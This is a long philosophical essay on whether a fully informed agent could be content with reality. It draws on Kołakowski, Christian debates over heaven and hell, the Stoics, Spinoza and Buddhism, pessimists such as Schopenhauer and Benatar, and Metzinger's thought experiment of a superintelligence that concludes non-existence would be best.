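# Can fully informed agents be content with reality, and how stable are values under reflection?

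## What would it mean to know everything and be content?

Philosophers and religious thinkers have long asked whether a being that understood the world completely could be at peace with it. The question belongs to ethics, and partly to metaethics, the study of what kind of thing goodness is. It comes up in Buddhist accounts of enlightenment, Christian accounts of heaven, and modern theories on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the facts.

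In "Is God Happy?", an essay for The New York Review of Books, the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski wondered whether someone who has reached Nirvana is still aware of our world. If so, that person is also aware of evil and suffering, and Kołakowski could not see how anyone aware of those could be perfectly happy. He had the same worry about people in heaven.

Even without the theology, there is a puzzle about how any agent could know everything that happens, care about what we care about, such as children not dying in pain, and still be content. Any two of these go together easily, but all three are hard to combine, because caring about something ordinarily means being troubled when it goes badly, and a great deal goes badly.

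There is no strict contradiction, though, unless we add the premise that the world, measured by our values, falls below the level contentment requires. Someone who wants to escape the conflict can therefore give up the knowledge, give up the values, deny the premise, or try to make the premise false.

### Four ways out

One way to be content is to know less. According to legend, Siddhartha, the future Buddha, grew up in a palace without learning that people age, get sick and die. Then he saw a decrepit old man, a very sick man and a corpse, and left to become a monk. Kołakowski thought the prince's early happiness depended entirely on his ignorance, and that hardly anyone can be happy in that way now except some fortunate children under five.

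An agent might know everything and be content because it cares differently. If nothing could disturb it, it would have peace of mind whatever it knew. Kołakowski compared this state to the happiness of a stone, and doubted that we would want to call it salvation.

A fully informed agent could be content because it finds reality good enough. Leibniz held that we live in the best of all possible worlds, and Alexander Pope wrote that "whatever is, is right", but an agent could be content with much less. McPherson (2024) contrasts a "choosing-controlling" stance towards the world with an "accepting-appreciating" one. He gives priority to acceptance, partly because our efforts will never bring about perfection and we need some way of being at home in an imperfect world. This acceptance is not resignation, since McPherson still leaves an important place for choosing and controlling.

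**One escape is to change the world.** John Stuart Mill, in *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, a passage from *Utilitarianism* (1863), blamed bad education and social arrangements for keeping a happy life from almost everyone who lacked one. Kołakowski went further and imagined a state in which God has saved every human being. But the saved in his picture have forgotten the sorrows of the past, and an agent that knows everything cannot forget. Even if the world were mended from today onwards, such an agent would still have to come to terms with all of history, so this escape probably has to be combined with one of the others.

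### What the agent knows

Full information means vividly grasped knowledge of every fact that bears on a choice or an attitude. The strongest versions require knowledge of every fact there is. The strongest version is the natural one for an attitude to reality as a whole, since it is hard to name a fact that could not bear on it. A person's *fully informed self* is who that person would be if they had full information and made no errors of reasoning.

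The simplest part of being fully informed is knowing plain matters of fact. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has recently become severely allergic to cherries. If he learned of the allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie. A fully informed person must also know the logical consequences of the facts. Someone could know every entry in a firm's ledger without noticing that the firm is bankrupt, and we would not call that person fully informed about the firm.

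Knowing everything would also include knowing what experiences are like. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, described a person with a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get the thing they desired. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls likewise wanted a person choosing a plan of life to review what carrying it out would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives an example of why this knowledge matters. A young man raised in a monastery can stay a monk or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses the monastery, but he has no conception of the other lives, and one of them might have suited him better. A written description of gardening would do little to show him what a gardener's life is like.

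The conflict between being fully informed and being content is much sharper if full information must be vivid. Many people know roughly how many children die each year of preventable disease, and they still go about their day calmly. Perhaps this shows that knowledge and contentment are compatible. Or perhaps these people don't know the fact as vividly as full information requires, in which case their composure reflects a mild lack of knowledge.

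Heathwood restricts the facts to *non-evaluative* ones, which do not already include what is good or bad. Some philosophers define a person's good by what that person would want when informed. They need this restriction because otherwise the person's information could include what is good for them, and the definition would be circular.

### What contentment is

Contentment is the modest state of being satisfied, on the whole, with how things are. Kołakowski set it aside in a parenthesis, where he said that he did not have in mind being happy with one's seat on an airplane. Someone could therefore agree with his entire essay, including its doubts about perfect happiness, and still think that a fully informed agent might be content.

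Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment, and accused his opponents of confusing them. A being with few capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying them all. A highly endowed being will always feel that any happiness it can look for, "as the world is constituted", is imperfect. Mill thought this made the second being harder to content, but not less happy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) explains that happiness, in one sense of the word, is a state of mind, and that theorists disagree about which one: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, a person's overall emotional condition, or a favorable attitude to one's life as a whole. Contentment is closest to the last of these, which psychologists call life satisfaction. But contentment with reality is broader than life satisfaction, because it has to take in other people's lives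 as well as one's own.

In its other sense, happiness means *well-being*, or what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good. Theories of well-being fall into three families.

- Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain.
- Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, and many of them count only the wants of an informed person.
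- Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

The choice between theories of well-being affects how much a person could lose by knowing everything. If knowledge is on the objective list, a person made miserable by the truth has still gained something. A hedonist would have to say that the person has gained nothing, unless the knowledge brings pleasure later.

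A person can become more content without becoming better off. The encyclopedia's entry on happiness describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with more gratitude, but who believes he is worse off. Both judgments may be correct. This is partly because being satisfied means judging that things are good enough, and a person's values may do little to determine what counts as enough. With the same values, one might reasonably settle for a two out of ten or hold out for a nine. Some social scientists nevertheless equate well-being with life satisfaction. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that their view is actually a desire theory, one concerned with a person's desires about life as a whole.

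If the bar is that loose, two agents could know the same facts and hold the same values, yet only one of them might be content. Finding reality good enough is then easier, but also less of an achievement. Mill, for one, thought a happy life rested on not expecting more from life than it can give.

Approving of how things are means judging that they are as they ought to be, which contentment does not require. A plaintiff who accepts a settlement may be content with it and still think it unjust.

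### Which values count as ours

The conflict would be easy to resolve if the agent could have any values at all. An agent that wanted only for rocks to exist would be content with this universe. So the agent's values have to be continuous with ours, meaning that it must have reached them from present human values through steps of learning and reflection, not by replacement. Coming to care about animals after learning how they live would be such a step, while losing compassion because of a drug would be a replacement.

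Rawls gave the best-known description of such steps. He began with *considered judgments*, the moral judgments people make when they are reasonably well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. One then looks for general principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment clash, one revises whichever seems less credible, repeating this until they fit. Rawls called the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*.

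Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after Rawls, discusses rationing health care by age in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people at first think that rationing treatment by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, while people do not change race. A rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person with less than another if it applies across whole lifetimes. Some conclude that rationing by age might be acceptable in some conditions. They change their minds about this case because they care about equality, as they did before.

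An equilibrium is narrow if a person has only organized existing judgments into principles, and wide if the person has also considered rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology or economics. Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, objected to the common view that a moral theory consists only of judgments and principles. He thought that with only those two levels, nobody could justify a moral theory without giving the judgments a special authority and calling them intuitions. Background theories can provide independent support, as long as they do not rest on the same judgments.

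Wide reflection can radically change a person's values. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* includes the possibility of moral conversion, in which someone comes to accept the outlook of a Marx or a Nietzsche and drops most of their earlier beliefs. If each step came through argument and learning, the new values developed continuously from the old ones, but their content may be almost unrecognizable. This is awkward for anyone who regards caring differently as a cheat, because reflection itself might lead a person to care differently.

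Rawls and Daniels also did not promise that a reflective equilibrium would last. Daniels expected people to revise theirs as new considerations came up, and Rawls allowed that where a person ended up might depend on their starting judgments or on the course their reflection happened to take.

### Is there anything to be right about?

Realists about value think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this and trace value in some way to the attitudes of those who value things. Hobbes, an early example, wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man calls good whatever he desires, there being "nothing simply or absolutely so". Spinoza agreed that we judge a thing good because we desire it. Aristotle had held the opposite, that we desire things because we think them good.

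If the realists are right, a being that knew everything would know how good the world is, and its contentment could be correct or mistaken, much as a belief can. If the anti-realists are right, there is no further fact about how good the world is, so an agent that understood all the suffering in history and didn't care would not have overlooked anything. We could still object to it, but our objection would come from our own values, and the puzzle would depend entirely on the requirement that the agent's values be continuous with ours.

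Reflective equilibrium does not settle whether there are objective moral truths, since realists and anti-realists can both use it. Some realists take a well-tested equilibrium as evidence of moral truth. Rawls described the search for one as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, and later claimed only as much objectivity for his theory as politics needs.

### Satisfied with the world, settled in one's values

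Whether a fully informed agent is satisfied with the world is a separate question from whether its values are stable under reflection, meaning that it would keep them after reflecting further. An agent can have stable values and still be discontented. Consider a reformer who has spent forty years campaigning against prisons that he thinks are cruel. He has heard the opposing arguments and kept his values, and the prisons still bother him because he has kept them. Mill's Socrates is also dissatisfied, but he sees exactly what is wrong and would not trade places with a satisfied fool.

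The opposite combination, real contentment with a judgment that has hardly been tested, is at least as common. Someone may be perfectly content with a hospital that ignores age when allocating treatment, then encounter Daniels's argument the next day and change their view of fairness.

Discontent can also change values. People who cannot have what they want sometimes stop wanting it, and philosophers call their reduced desires *adaptive preferences*. An agent that became content this way would have given up its old values. Values can fade without reflection too. Mill observed that many people who are full of noble enthusiasm in youth later become indolent and selfish, and he blamed work and company that did not sustain their better feelings. Such a change is weak evidence about whether their youthful values would have survived an honest examination.

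### Glad, sad, or both

Opinions vary widely, and the science writer John Horgan considers three answers in his Scientific American essay *Should Reality Make Us Glad or Sad?*

He counts the Buddha, Plato, and Spinoza among those who think the truth would make us glad. The Buddha taught that seeing things as they are brings a serenity that no misfortune can disturb. Plato described the soul leaving the cave of illusion and meeting the eternal forms with rapture. Spinoza hoped for "continuous, supreme, and unending happiness" and thought he could find it in contemplating God, by which he meant the rational order of nature. So a philosopher can, like Spinoza, deny that things are good apart from our desires and still expect the truth to make us glad.

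Horgan finds sadness the more rational response, because we will die and lose everything we love, and physics predicts that the universe will end cold and dark. The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein told him that, in her experience, knowledge had not brought happiness. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds, pointed to the "trillions of creatures" that have suffered at the hands of others during evolution. William James observed that some mystical visions are desolate and hostile to life, and Horgan borrows his question of why we should believe only the heavenly ones.

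The third answer came from Ann Shulgin, who explored psychedelic drugs with her husband, the chemist Alexander Shulgin. Horgan told her the drugs had pulled him towards both ecstatic connection and terrifying alienation, and asked which view was true. She said the truth was on "the knife edge between the two", because the darkness and the life both exist. Horgan doubts he will ever balance there, and thinks he may just become more content with flopping from one side to the other.

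## Can anyone who knows of all the suffering in the world be happy?

Kołakowski's doubts about Nirvana and heaven rest on a short argument. He never sets it out in order, but it runs through every case in his essay for The New York Review of Books:

1. Anyone who is aware of our world is aware of the evil and suffering in it.
2. Being truly human involves compassion, and a compassionate person shares in the pain of others as well as in their joy.
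3. Nobody who shares in that pain is perfectly happy.

So no one who is aware of our world, and still human in this sense, is perfectly happy. The young Siddhartha is no exception, because he was unaware of the suffering. Someone in Nirvana or a soul in heaven might be happy because they are cut off from the earth, though Kołakowski wonders what kind of reality such a person belongs to. Otherwise they must know about suffering and be unmoved by it. Both religions promise perfect serenity, which Kołakowski takes to mean that nothing can alter one's state of mind, so he compares this happiness to that of a stone. *Is God Happy?* in First Things replies that the Christian heaven is dynamic, unlike a stone's inert existence. That may be so, but a soul that can still be moved by joy can presumably be moved by sorrow too.

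Kołakowski is not a complete pessimist. Unlike Schopenhauer, he thinks that love, art and good conversation are real goods and not merely the absence of pain. They strengthen us, but they do nothing about evil or suffering. He is less convincing when he says flatly that a believer who accepts that whatever is, is right, and who feels the goodness of the universe every day, isn't happy either. His reason would have to be the third premise, but the believer would dispute it, since one might share in someone's pain while feeling sure that all will be well.

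Kołakowski set contentment aside, and his argument extends to it only if we add that the pain we share with others is great. Any such pain is enough to spoil perfect happiness, but only a lot of it spoils contentment, and Kołakowski does not discuss amounts. A widow can grieve for her husband every day and still be satisfied, on the whole, with her life and even with the world. The added premise is more plausible for a fully informed agent, because that agent vividly grasps every bereavement there has ever been. But it also grasps every wedding and recovery, and compassion, as Kołakowski describes it, means sharing joy as well as pain. Whether such an agent would be content depends on what the world contains and on how good the agent needs the world to be.

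### An unmoved God

Kołakowski also asks whether God is happy. Love makes the lover happy when it is returned, but many people ignore or hate God. If human misery moves God, he must live in constant sorrow. If it doesn't, he is indifferent, and Kołakowski cannot see how an indifferent being could be a loving father.

Much of classical theology holds that nothing outside God can make him suffer or change how he feels, but denies that this makes him indifferent. This doctrine is called *divine impassibility*, and a distinction made by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas helps to defend it. In *The relations of the saints towards the damned*, available online at New Advent, he explains that compassion can be a passion, which means being upset, or a choice, which means wanting someone's misery to end. He ascribes the second kind to God. A surgeon who operates calmly on a terrified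 patient isn't indifferent to the patient, and God's calm might be like that.

This amounts to rejecting Kołakowski's second premise, at least for God. It is hard to say whether love could consist of will without feeling. A reader's comment on a blog post by the philosopher Eric Reitan, *Universalism and the Argument from God's Love for the Blessed* (2013), suggested that suffering has to disturb us because we are selfish and would otherwise do nothing about it, whereas a perfectly good being would help anyway. That is a reasonable account of the purpose of distress, but distress may also be part of caring about someone. If a parent did everything possible for a dying child and felt nothing, most people would think something was missing, even though the parent needed no further motive to help.

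Some philosophers reject impassibility, the doctrine that God cannot suffer. Alvin Plantinga, quoted in William Lane Craig's *Talbott's Universalism* (1991), believes that God's capacity for suffering exceeds ours as much as his capacity for knowledge does. Plantinga's God accepts suffering to overcome evil, and he may well approve of that choice, but he is not serene.

### Heaven with hell in view

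Christian philosophers have argued about whether the saved can be happy while other people are in hell forever. This is a harder version of Kołakowski's question because the suffering never ends and some of the saved will know the sufferers personally. Christians have also traditionally held that the saved love perfectly and enjoy perfect bliss, so nobody can suppose that the saved are a little callous or a little sad without giving up part of that doctrine.

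Aquinas thought that the saved see the sufferings of the damned perfectly. He argued that we know a thing better when we compare it with its contrary, so the sight makes them enjoy their own happiness more and thank God for it. Nobody in heaven pities the damned, though God and the angels pity sinners who are still alive. Aquinas held that pity by choice, the wish that someone's misery should end, is reasonable only while the misery can end consistently with God's justice. He denied that the saints enjoy the torments themselves, though he is often accused of saying so, because enjoying another's suffering as such would be hatred. The saints rejoice in God's justice and their own deliverance, and the punishment causes their joy only indirectly.

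Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American preacher, was less careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* quotes him imagining that the saints will rejoice when they see the smoke and hear the "dolorous shrieks and cries" of the damned, who were once in the same circumstances as the saints.

Aquinas's saints keep their knowledge and their happiness, but they no longer wish the damned well in the way that matters most to the damned. Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian of the early nineteenth century, thought that losing this goodwill would be a step backwards. If the saved are perfected human beings, he argued, their sympathy must extend to everyone. In the passages from his *Christian Faith* that the blog PostBarthian reproduces, he also denies that the saved would be spared pain because the punishment is just. He says that even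 in this life, deserved suffering calls for deeper compassion than undeserved suffering. He adds that on earth we can always hope for the sufferer, while the saved could have no such hope for the damned.

Schleiermacher adds that the saved would remember being no better than the damned. He thought their sympathy would have a "piercing quality" because the same arrangement of the world had worked out well for them and badly for the damned. This argument is a good reply to Edwards in particular, whose theology implied that he deserved hell himself.

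The encyclopedia entry includes a real case that counts against Aquinas. A reporter asked the mother of Ted Bundy, who murdered many young women, whether she could still support her son. She wept and shook as she said that of course she did. She did not support his crimes, or even object to how severe his punishment was. So someone can accept a punishment and still grieve over it, and most of us would think less of her love if she had been able to rejoice.

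Craig instead limited what the saved know or think about. He was willing to grant that knowing about a loved one's damnation would ruin supreme happiness, and suggested two ways the saved might escape this. God might erase the knowledge, as we sometimes mercifully shield people from painful facts they don't need to know. Or the experience of being with Christ might be so overwhelming that the saved never think about the damned, though they still know about them. In *Knowledge of the Fate of the Damned*, Craig (2008) preferred the second suggestion, and pointed out that we are not conscious of most of what we know. He gave the example of someone having a leg amputated on a battlefield without anesthetic, who would be in too much pain to think of their child, and asked us to imagine a joy far more intense than that pain.

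Thomas Talbott's *Craig on the Possibility of Eternal Damnation* (1992) answered both suggestions. Talbott defends universalism, the doctrine that God eventually saves everyone. He holds that the happiness most worth having would survive learning the full truth about the universe, and that only someone filled with love for others can have it. He compares erasing the knowledge to a lobotomy. If a person's whole family is in hell, God would have to remove every memory of them, and it is unclear how much of the person would remain. Talbott agrees that we may rightly hide painful facts from some people, such as a critically injured woman whose child has died in the same accident, but he thinks we do so only because they are too ill or too immature to bear them. He argues that no loving father would want to stay blissfully ignorant of what had happened to his murdered daughter.

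As for the overwhelming joy, Talbott grants in *Reply to Craig* that many experiences could drive even a daughter's murder out of one's immediate consciousness, but he thinks the kind of experience matters. His own mother nearly died after giving birth to twins and had what she took to be an encounter with God, the best part of which was a sense that her children would be all right whatever happened to her. Talbott argues that an experience like that couldn't both deepen her love for her children and make her forget them, and that an ecstasy that did make her forget them would be more like a drug.

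Craig never accepted that happiness must survive full disclosure. He asks why, if people are supremely happy, it should matter that being aware of some further fact would change that. That may be a fair question for the purposes of Christian doctrine. But full information has to be vivid, and knowledge that never comes to mind isn't vivid, so neither of his suggestions describes a fully informed agent who is happy. In his picture, only God is aware of everything, and God alone bears the pain of knowing about the lost, forever. Talbott wonders why God would willingly make himself eternally miserable.

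### Sad facts and sad people

In *Is the Existence of Heaven Compatible with the Existence of Hell?*, James Cain (2002) argues that you can love people and know that they are miserable without being less happy. Nearly everyone else in this debate assumes the opposite. In Cain's example, you are at a party while a friend sulks at home. The friend has done this many times and is being stubborn, and there is nothing reasonable you can do. You recognize that this is unfortunate for your friend, but you enjoy the party as much as ever. Cain sees no defect in your love or in your feelings. "Recognizing something as a sad state of affairs need not make one sad," he writes, and respect for people's autonomy might let us be at peace even with their foolish decisions.

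Cain has in mind a mild hell, in which people have rejected God and suffer only from the separation. Even so, his example would be less persuasive if the friend were at home in agony rather than sulking. Cain admits that he cannot infer anything about heaven from an example about a party. He only wants to cast doubt on Reitan's general principle that people are happy to the extent that they approve of the state they find themselves in.

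Reitan's 2013 post contains a possible answer. Emotions are about something, and perfect joy includes a judgment that one's circumstances warrant it. People could be wrong about that only if they were ignorant of the circumstances or had distorted values, and neither is true of the saved. Cain's partygoer can be happy despite the friend at home because enjoying a party is about the party. Reitan's principle is more plausible for an attitude to reality as a whole, because that attitude is about everyone, including the friend.

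Reitan allows that one could accept a heaven less blissful than the tradition has supposed. The saved would keep their knowledge and their love, and some grief would be mixed into their joy forever. He would adopt this view only if the other arguments forced him to. But as an account of contentment, it is the most promising of the options so far, because a person can grieve and be content. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that nobody could be even marginally happy in heaven while a husband or a child was in hell.

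Reitan and John Kronen prefer to conclude that hell is not eternal for anyone. In *God's Final Victory* (2011), they argue that the saved have perfect bliss, love everyone, and would know if anyone were damned forever, which would spoil their bliss. Since God gives perfect bliss to at least some people, they reason, he must save everyone. They treat this as a presumption that stronger arguments could overturn. In *A discussion with Eric Reitan about the case for Universalism*, Reitan told the theologian Chris Tilling that the book compares how well eternal hell and universal salvation fit with other Christian teachings, and what a believer would have to give up to accept each.

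Universalists hold that the saved can know what happens to others, love them and still be happy, because everyone is eventually saved. But past suffering still happened. Reitan's argument concerns a tragedy that never ends, which the saved would never stop grieving, and he could say that grief over the Black Death will be out of place once God has healed all its victims. Someone who thinks an evil is still worth grieving after it ends would disagree. Someone who doubts that the victims will ever be healed can reverse the argument and conclude that, because some suffering is never made good, no one who knows about it and loves the sufferers is perfectly happy. Kołakowski reached roughly this conclusion.

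### Peace through understanding

The Stoics, Spinoza and the Buddhists thought we could be content even if the world didn't improve. They held, in different ways, that our distress at the world depends on a mistake, and that understanding would remove this distress.

The Stoics taught that distress is a false judgment of value, namely the opinion that something bad is present and that one ought to be upset about it. They held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Health, money and even the life of one's child are "preferred indifferents", which a wise person will choose when they are available but does not need to live well. A sage therefore still feels joy, but nothing that corresponds to grief. Epictetus, who had been a slave, advised his students to sympathize with a weeping man in words, and even to groan along with him, but not to groan inwardly. He also quoted Chrysippus, an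 earlier head of the Stoic school, as saying that if he knew fate had made him ill today, he would want to be ill. A fully informed Stoic would apparently want everything that happens, because the Stoics believed that a rational providence had arranged it.

Spinoza's providence has no purposes. In Part V of the *Ethics* (1677), he claims that the more the mind understands things as necessary, the more power it has over its emotions. For example, we are less sad about losing something once we see that we could not have kept it, and nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk, because we regard this as natural. Spinoza also claims that an emotion stops being a passion when we form a clear idea of it, and that understanding the causes of our sadness gives us an active pleasure that can replace the sadness. He holds that a mind with only adequate ideas would have no concept of evil. He considers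 pity useless in a rational person, who would help others without it, but he calls people inhuman if neither reason nor pity moves them to help.

It is doubtful that people find peace by understanding that something had to happen. This understanding takes away regret, and perhaps anger, but it isn't obvious why it should take away sorrow. If a doctor tells grieving parents that nobody could have saved their son, they may stop tormenting themselves about what they should have done, but they will still miss him. The baby example works because babies lose nothing by not talking yet.

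For Buddhists, the mistake is craving, along with the belief in a lasting self that supports it. An early discourse compares physical pain to an arrow. An untrained person is soon hit by a second arrow, the grief and resistance that the mind adds, while a trained person feels only the first. Buddhists cultivate equanimity together with compassion. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa warned that compassion fails when it produces sorrow, and that the indifference of an ignorant person is easy to mistake for equanimity.

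This answers Kołakowski directly. On this view, compassion includes awareness of suffering and the wish to end it, but it doesn't have to hurt. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva asked why anyone should be dejected about something they can remedy, and what use it is to be dejected about something they can't. Aquinas's saints see hell but remain in heaven, whereas Śāntideva described people who so delight in relieving others' pain that they plunge into the deepest hell like geese into a lotus pool.

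### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). We cannot abolish death or undo the past either, so it seems suspiciously convenient to discover that neither was ever worth being upset about.

Elster distinguished the fox from the sage. The fox's preference changes without its awareness, through a drive to reduce frustration. The Stoics, Spinozists and Buddhists recommend *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their desires because they want different ones. But this distinction doesn't fully answer the objection. A slave who deliberately stops wanting freedom has planned his character, but he has still lost a desire he had good reason to keep.

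A better reply is to ask why the person changed their mind. If someone stops wanting to be rich after getting to know several miserable millionaires, he has probably corrected a mistaken value, because he has learned something about wealth. If he stops because his business failed, he has learned only about his chances, and a value that may have been sound has weakened. Another test is whether he would want to be rich again if wealth came within reach, since what he has learned about wealth itself should not depend on whether he can get it.

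The Stoic view of wealth does well on this test, since Epictetus, a former slave, and Marcus Aurelius, an emperor, held much the same view. The Stoic view that a child's agony is not bad does worse. One of the Stoics' arguments was that we can use health or money badly, and that nothing we can use badly is really good. This shows at most that health is not always good, and agony could still be bad. Unless the Stoics have a better argument, a parent who came to believe that a child's agony is not bad would have lost a sound value.

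Spinoza's peace openly depends on the belief that things could not have been otherwise, and would end if we found that they could have been. He would reply that the belief is true, and that regret was always a factual error. That seems a fair defense of giving up regret, but not of giving up sorrow. Aquinas's saints look more like the fox than any of the philosophers do, because their pity stops when rescue becomes impossible, although the damned are suffering as much as before. Aquinas would say that their pity stops because the punishment is just, so his defense depends on whether an eternal punishment could be just.

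Buddhists are the least open to criticism here, since they still judge suffering to be bad and try to correct only the distress. Whether the distress is a mistake depends on whether they are right about the self, and some people will still feel that love without grief is a lesser love. But the peace Buddhists describe may not be contentment with reality. Śāntideva prayed to remain in the world for as long as space lasts, to dispel its miseries, and someone who prays for this is calm but not satisfied with how things are.

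## Would an unbiased account show life to be worth living?

Kołakowski's argument left open whether the world contains so much suffering that someone who knew all of it could not even be content. Most people, when asked, rate their own lives favorably. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters say their life is good* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, found that 74% agreed that their life is good and 16% disagreed. Pessimists reply that people misjudge their lives and would answer differently if they were fully informed.

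### Schopenhauer on wanting

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued for pessimism from the nature of desire. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he claimed that we want only what we lack, and that lacking something is painful. He thought satisfaction was only relief from this pain. A new desire soon replaces the old one, and if none does, we suffer from boredom instead, so life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He thought better circumstances would not help much, because willing is our inmost nature. In his view, we keep striving because we expect each thing we want to content us, and discover that it doesn't only once we have it.

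The view that pleasure is only relief from painful wanting fits a smoker's craving quite well. But someone who smells bread through an open door was not suffering from the lack of it a moment before. Wanting can also be pleasant, as it often is on the way home to a good dinner. And we can want what we already have, like a father who is playing with his daughter and wants to continue. Schopenhauer knew that beauty can absorb us without any earlier craving, but he explained this as a brief escape from willing, while most people would call it a pleasure. If some pleasures are more than relief, the nature of wanting does not settle whether life is good. The answer depends on how much pleasure and suffering life contains, which we may not be very good at estimating.

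### Benatar on judging one's own life

The philosopher David Benatar thinks we are bad at judging how good our lives are. His essay *No life is good*, on the Philosophy Press website, cites research in which people remembered good experiences more readily than bad ones, expected too much of the future, and mostly rated their own lives as better than average. People also compare themselves with one another, so they tend to overlook the bad things common to every life. *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility* (Marsh, 2014) gives the example of the Beatles' original drummer, who was dropped before the band became famous and is apparently glad of it. He may be deceiving himself, or he may really have had a happier life.

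Benatar admits that people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives. So he also argues that every life contains more bad than good, whichever theory of well-being one holds. Chronic pain is common, but there is no chronic pleasure. An injury can happen in a second and last a lifetime, while no benefit comes as quickly and lasts as long. Almost nobody would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in exchange for an hour of the best possible pleasure. We spend more time wanting things than enjoying them, and we know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know. Benatar concludes that we should not have children, but not that we should kill ourselves, partly because suicide harms the bereaved.

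He is better known for the asymmetry argument, which reaches the same conclusion. It holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore avoids the pain and misses nothing. This would count against creating even a blissful life with one toothache, so the argument doesn't depend on the claim that we misjudge our lives, and we can set it aside here.

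Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, points out that a single good life would refute Benatar's claim that no human life is good. Suppose Anna has many strong pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. Even if a unit of pain is worse than a unit of pleasure is good, Anna has so little pain that her pleasures could still outweigh it. Desires also differ in importance. Thomas Edison reportedly failed more than nine thousand times before he developed an effective battery. If we only counted his fulfilled and unfulfilled desires, this would be a disaster, even though he got what he mainly wanted.

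Benatar warns against judging human life only by human standards. He imagines a more miserable species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose optimists say that anyone with a much better life would no longer be one of them. That would be a poor reason to call their lives good. But we can also imagine lives much worse than ours, and Landau asks why the better ones should set the standard. Warren Buffett isn't poor just because he is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on earth.

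Landau also notes that psychologists usually describe our positive illusions as mild. If so, someone who rates their life as excellent probably has a life that is at least good. But the research he relies on deals largely with matters that an outsider can check, such as people's chances of finding a well-paid job. Nobody can check in the same way whether a life is good, so it is hard to know how large the error is when people judge their own lives. Marsh's view is more cautious than Benatar's, and so harder to dismiss. He thinks there is a real possibility that many of us are poorly placed to judge our lives, or that many lives, if judged properly, would turn out to be very mixed rather than good or bad.

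### A superintelligent pessimist

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that lacks our biases, has all of our scientific knowledge, understands our minds better than we do, and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. We accept it as an authority on ethics. After studying us, it concludes that non-existence would be in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. Anti-natalists hold that it is bad to bring people into existence, and they generally want humanity to end peacefully, by not having children.

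The superintelligence reasons from three premises. The first is that suffering outweighs joy in nearly all conscious creatures, by more than they could ever discover for themselves. The second is that suffering is especially urgent, because it comes with a pressing need for change and a feeling of losing control. Most of us already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The third is that evolution has given us an *existence bias*, a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing, which hides all this from us. Vinding's *Narrative Self-Deception* quotes Metzinger's related conjecture that we gloss over the ugly details of everyday life with a grandiose inner story that keeps us going.

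Metzinger does not predict this scenario or assign it a probability. He denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover, and says that it only tries to make our own intuitions consistent. He also grants that the first premise might be false, or that we might make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to our brains, perhaps with the machine's help. So the scenario shows at most that a kind and very well-informed adviser could conceivably conclude that life is bad, which is not evidence that the conclusion is true.

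In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that Metzinger doesn't explain how the adviser learned ethics. If it defined our values as whatever our choices reveal, it would see that we nearly always choose to live, and it could never conclude that we were biased. If it worked out what we would want if we were more principled and better informed, the answer would depend on how it resolved the conflicts within each person. Somebody would have to make those decisions before the adviser could start, and its pessimistic conclusion might come from those decisions.

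Gloor also thinks that Metzinger leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. A woman halfway through compiling a dictionary, for example, may want to live for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant next year will be. Gloor makes this objection while seeing merit in the idea of existence bias and thinking there are many reasons to prioritize reducing suffering.

### Is it a bias to want to exist?

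A bias is a departure from some standard. Gamblers who overrate their chances are biased because the real odds are worse than they think. It is less clear what standard we depart from when we want to go on living. Metzinger cannot appeal to moral facts, since he denies that there are any, so the standard has to come from our other preferences, such as the preference not to suffer. But then two of our preferences conflict, and we need a reason to call one of them the bias. Gloor asks whether we would let the adviser correct our preference for existing or would treat it as an axiom.

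The evolutionary origin of our fear of death is not a good enough reason to correct it. We probably fear death because the fear kept our ancestors alive, but we hate pain for much the same reason, so if that origin discredits our fear of death, it also discredits our hatred of pain.

A better reason to call the preference for existence a bias would be that it depends on a false belief. If a man wants to live only because he expects to recover, and he won't recover, full information would end the preference. Another reason would be that he disowns the preference, as many smokers disown their craving for cigarettes. Buddhists take something like this view of the craving for existence, and Metzinger links his concept of existence bias to theirs. Both tests need only the facts and the person's own attitudes, so we can speak of an existence bias in these cases without any independent standard.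 But plenty of people with an accurate and grim prognosis want to live, and are glad that they want to. If there are no facts about value, it is hard to say what they would be mistaken about.

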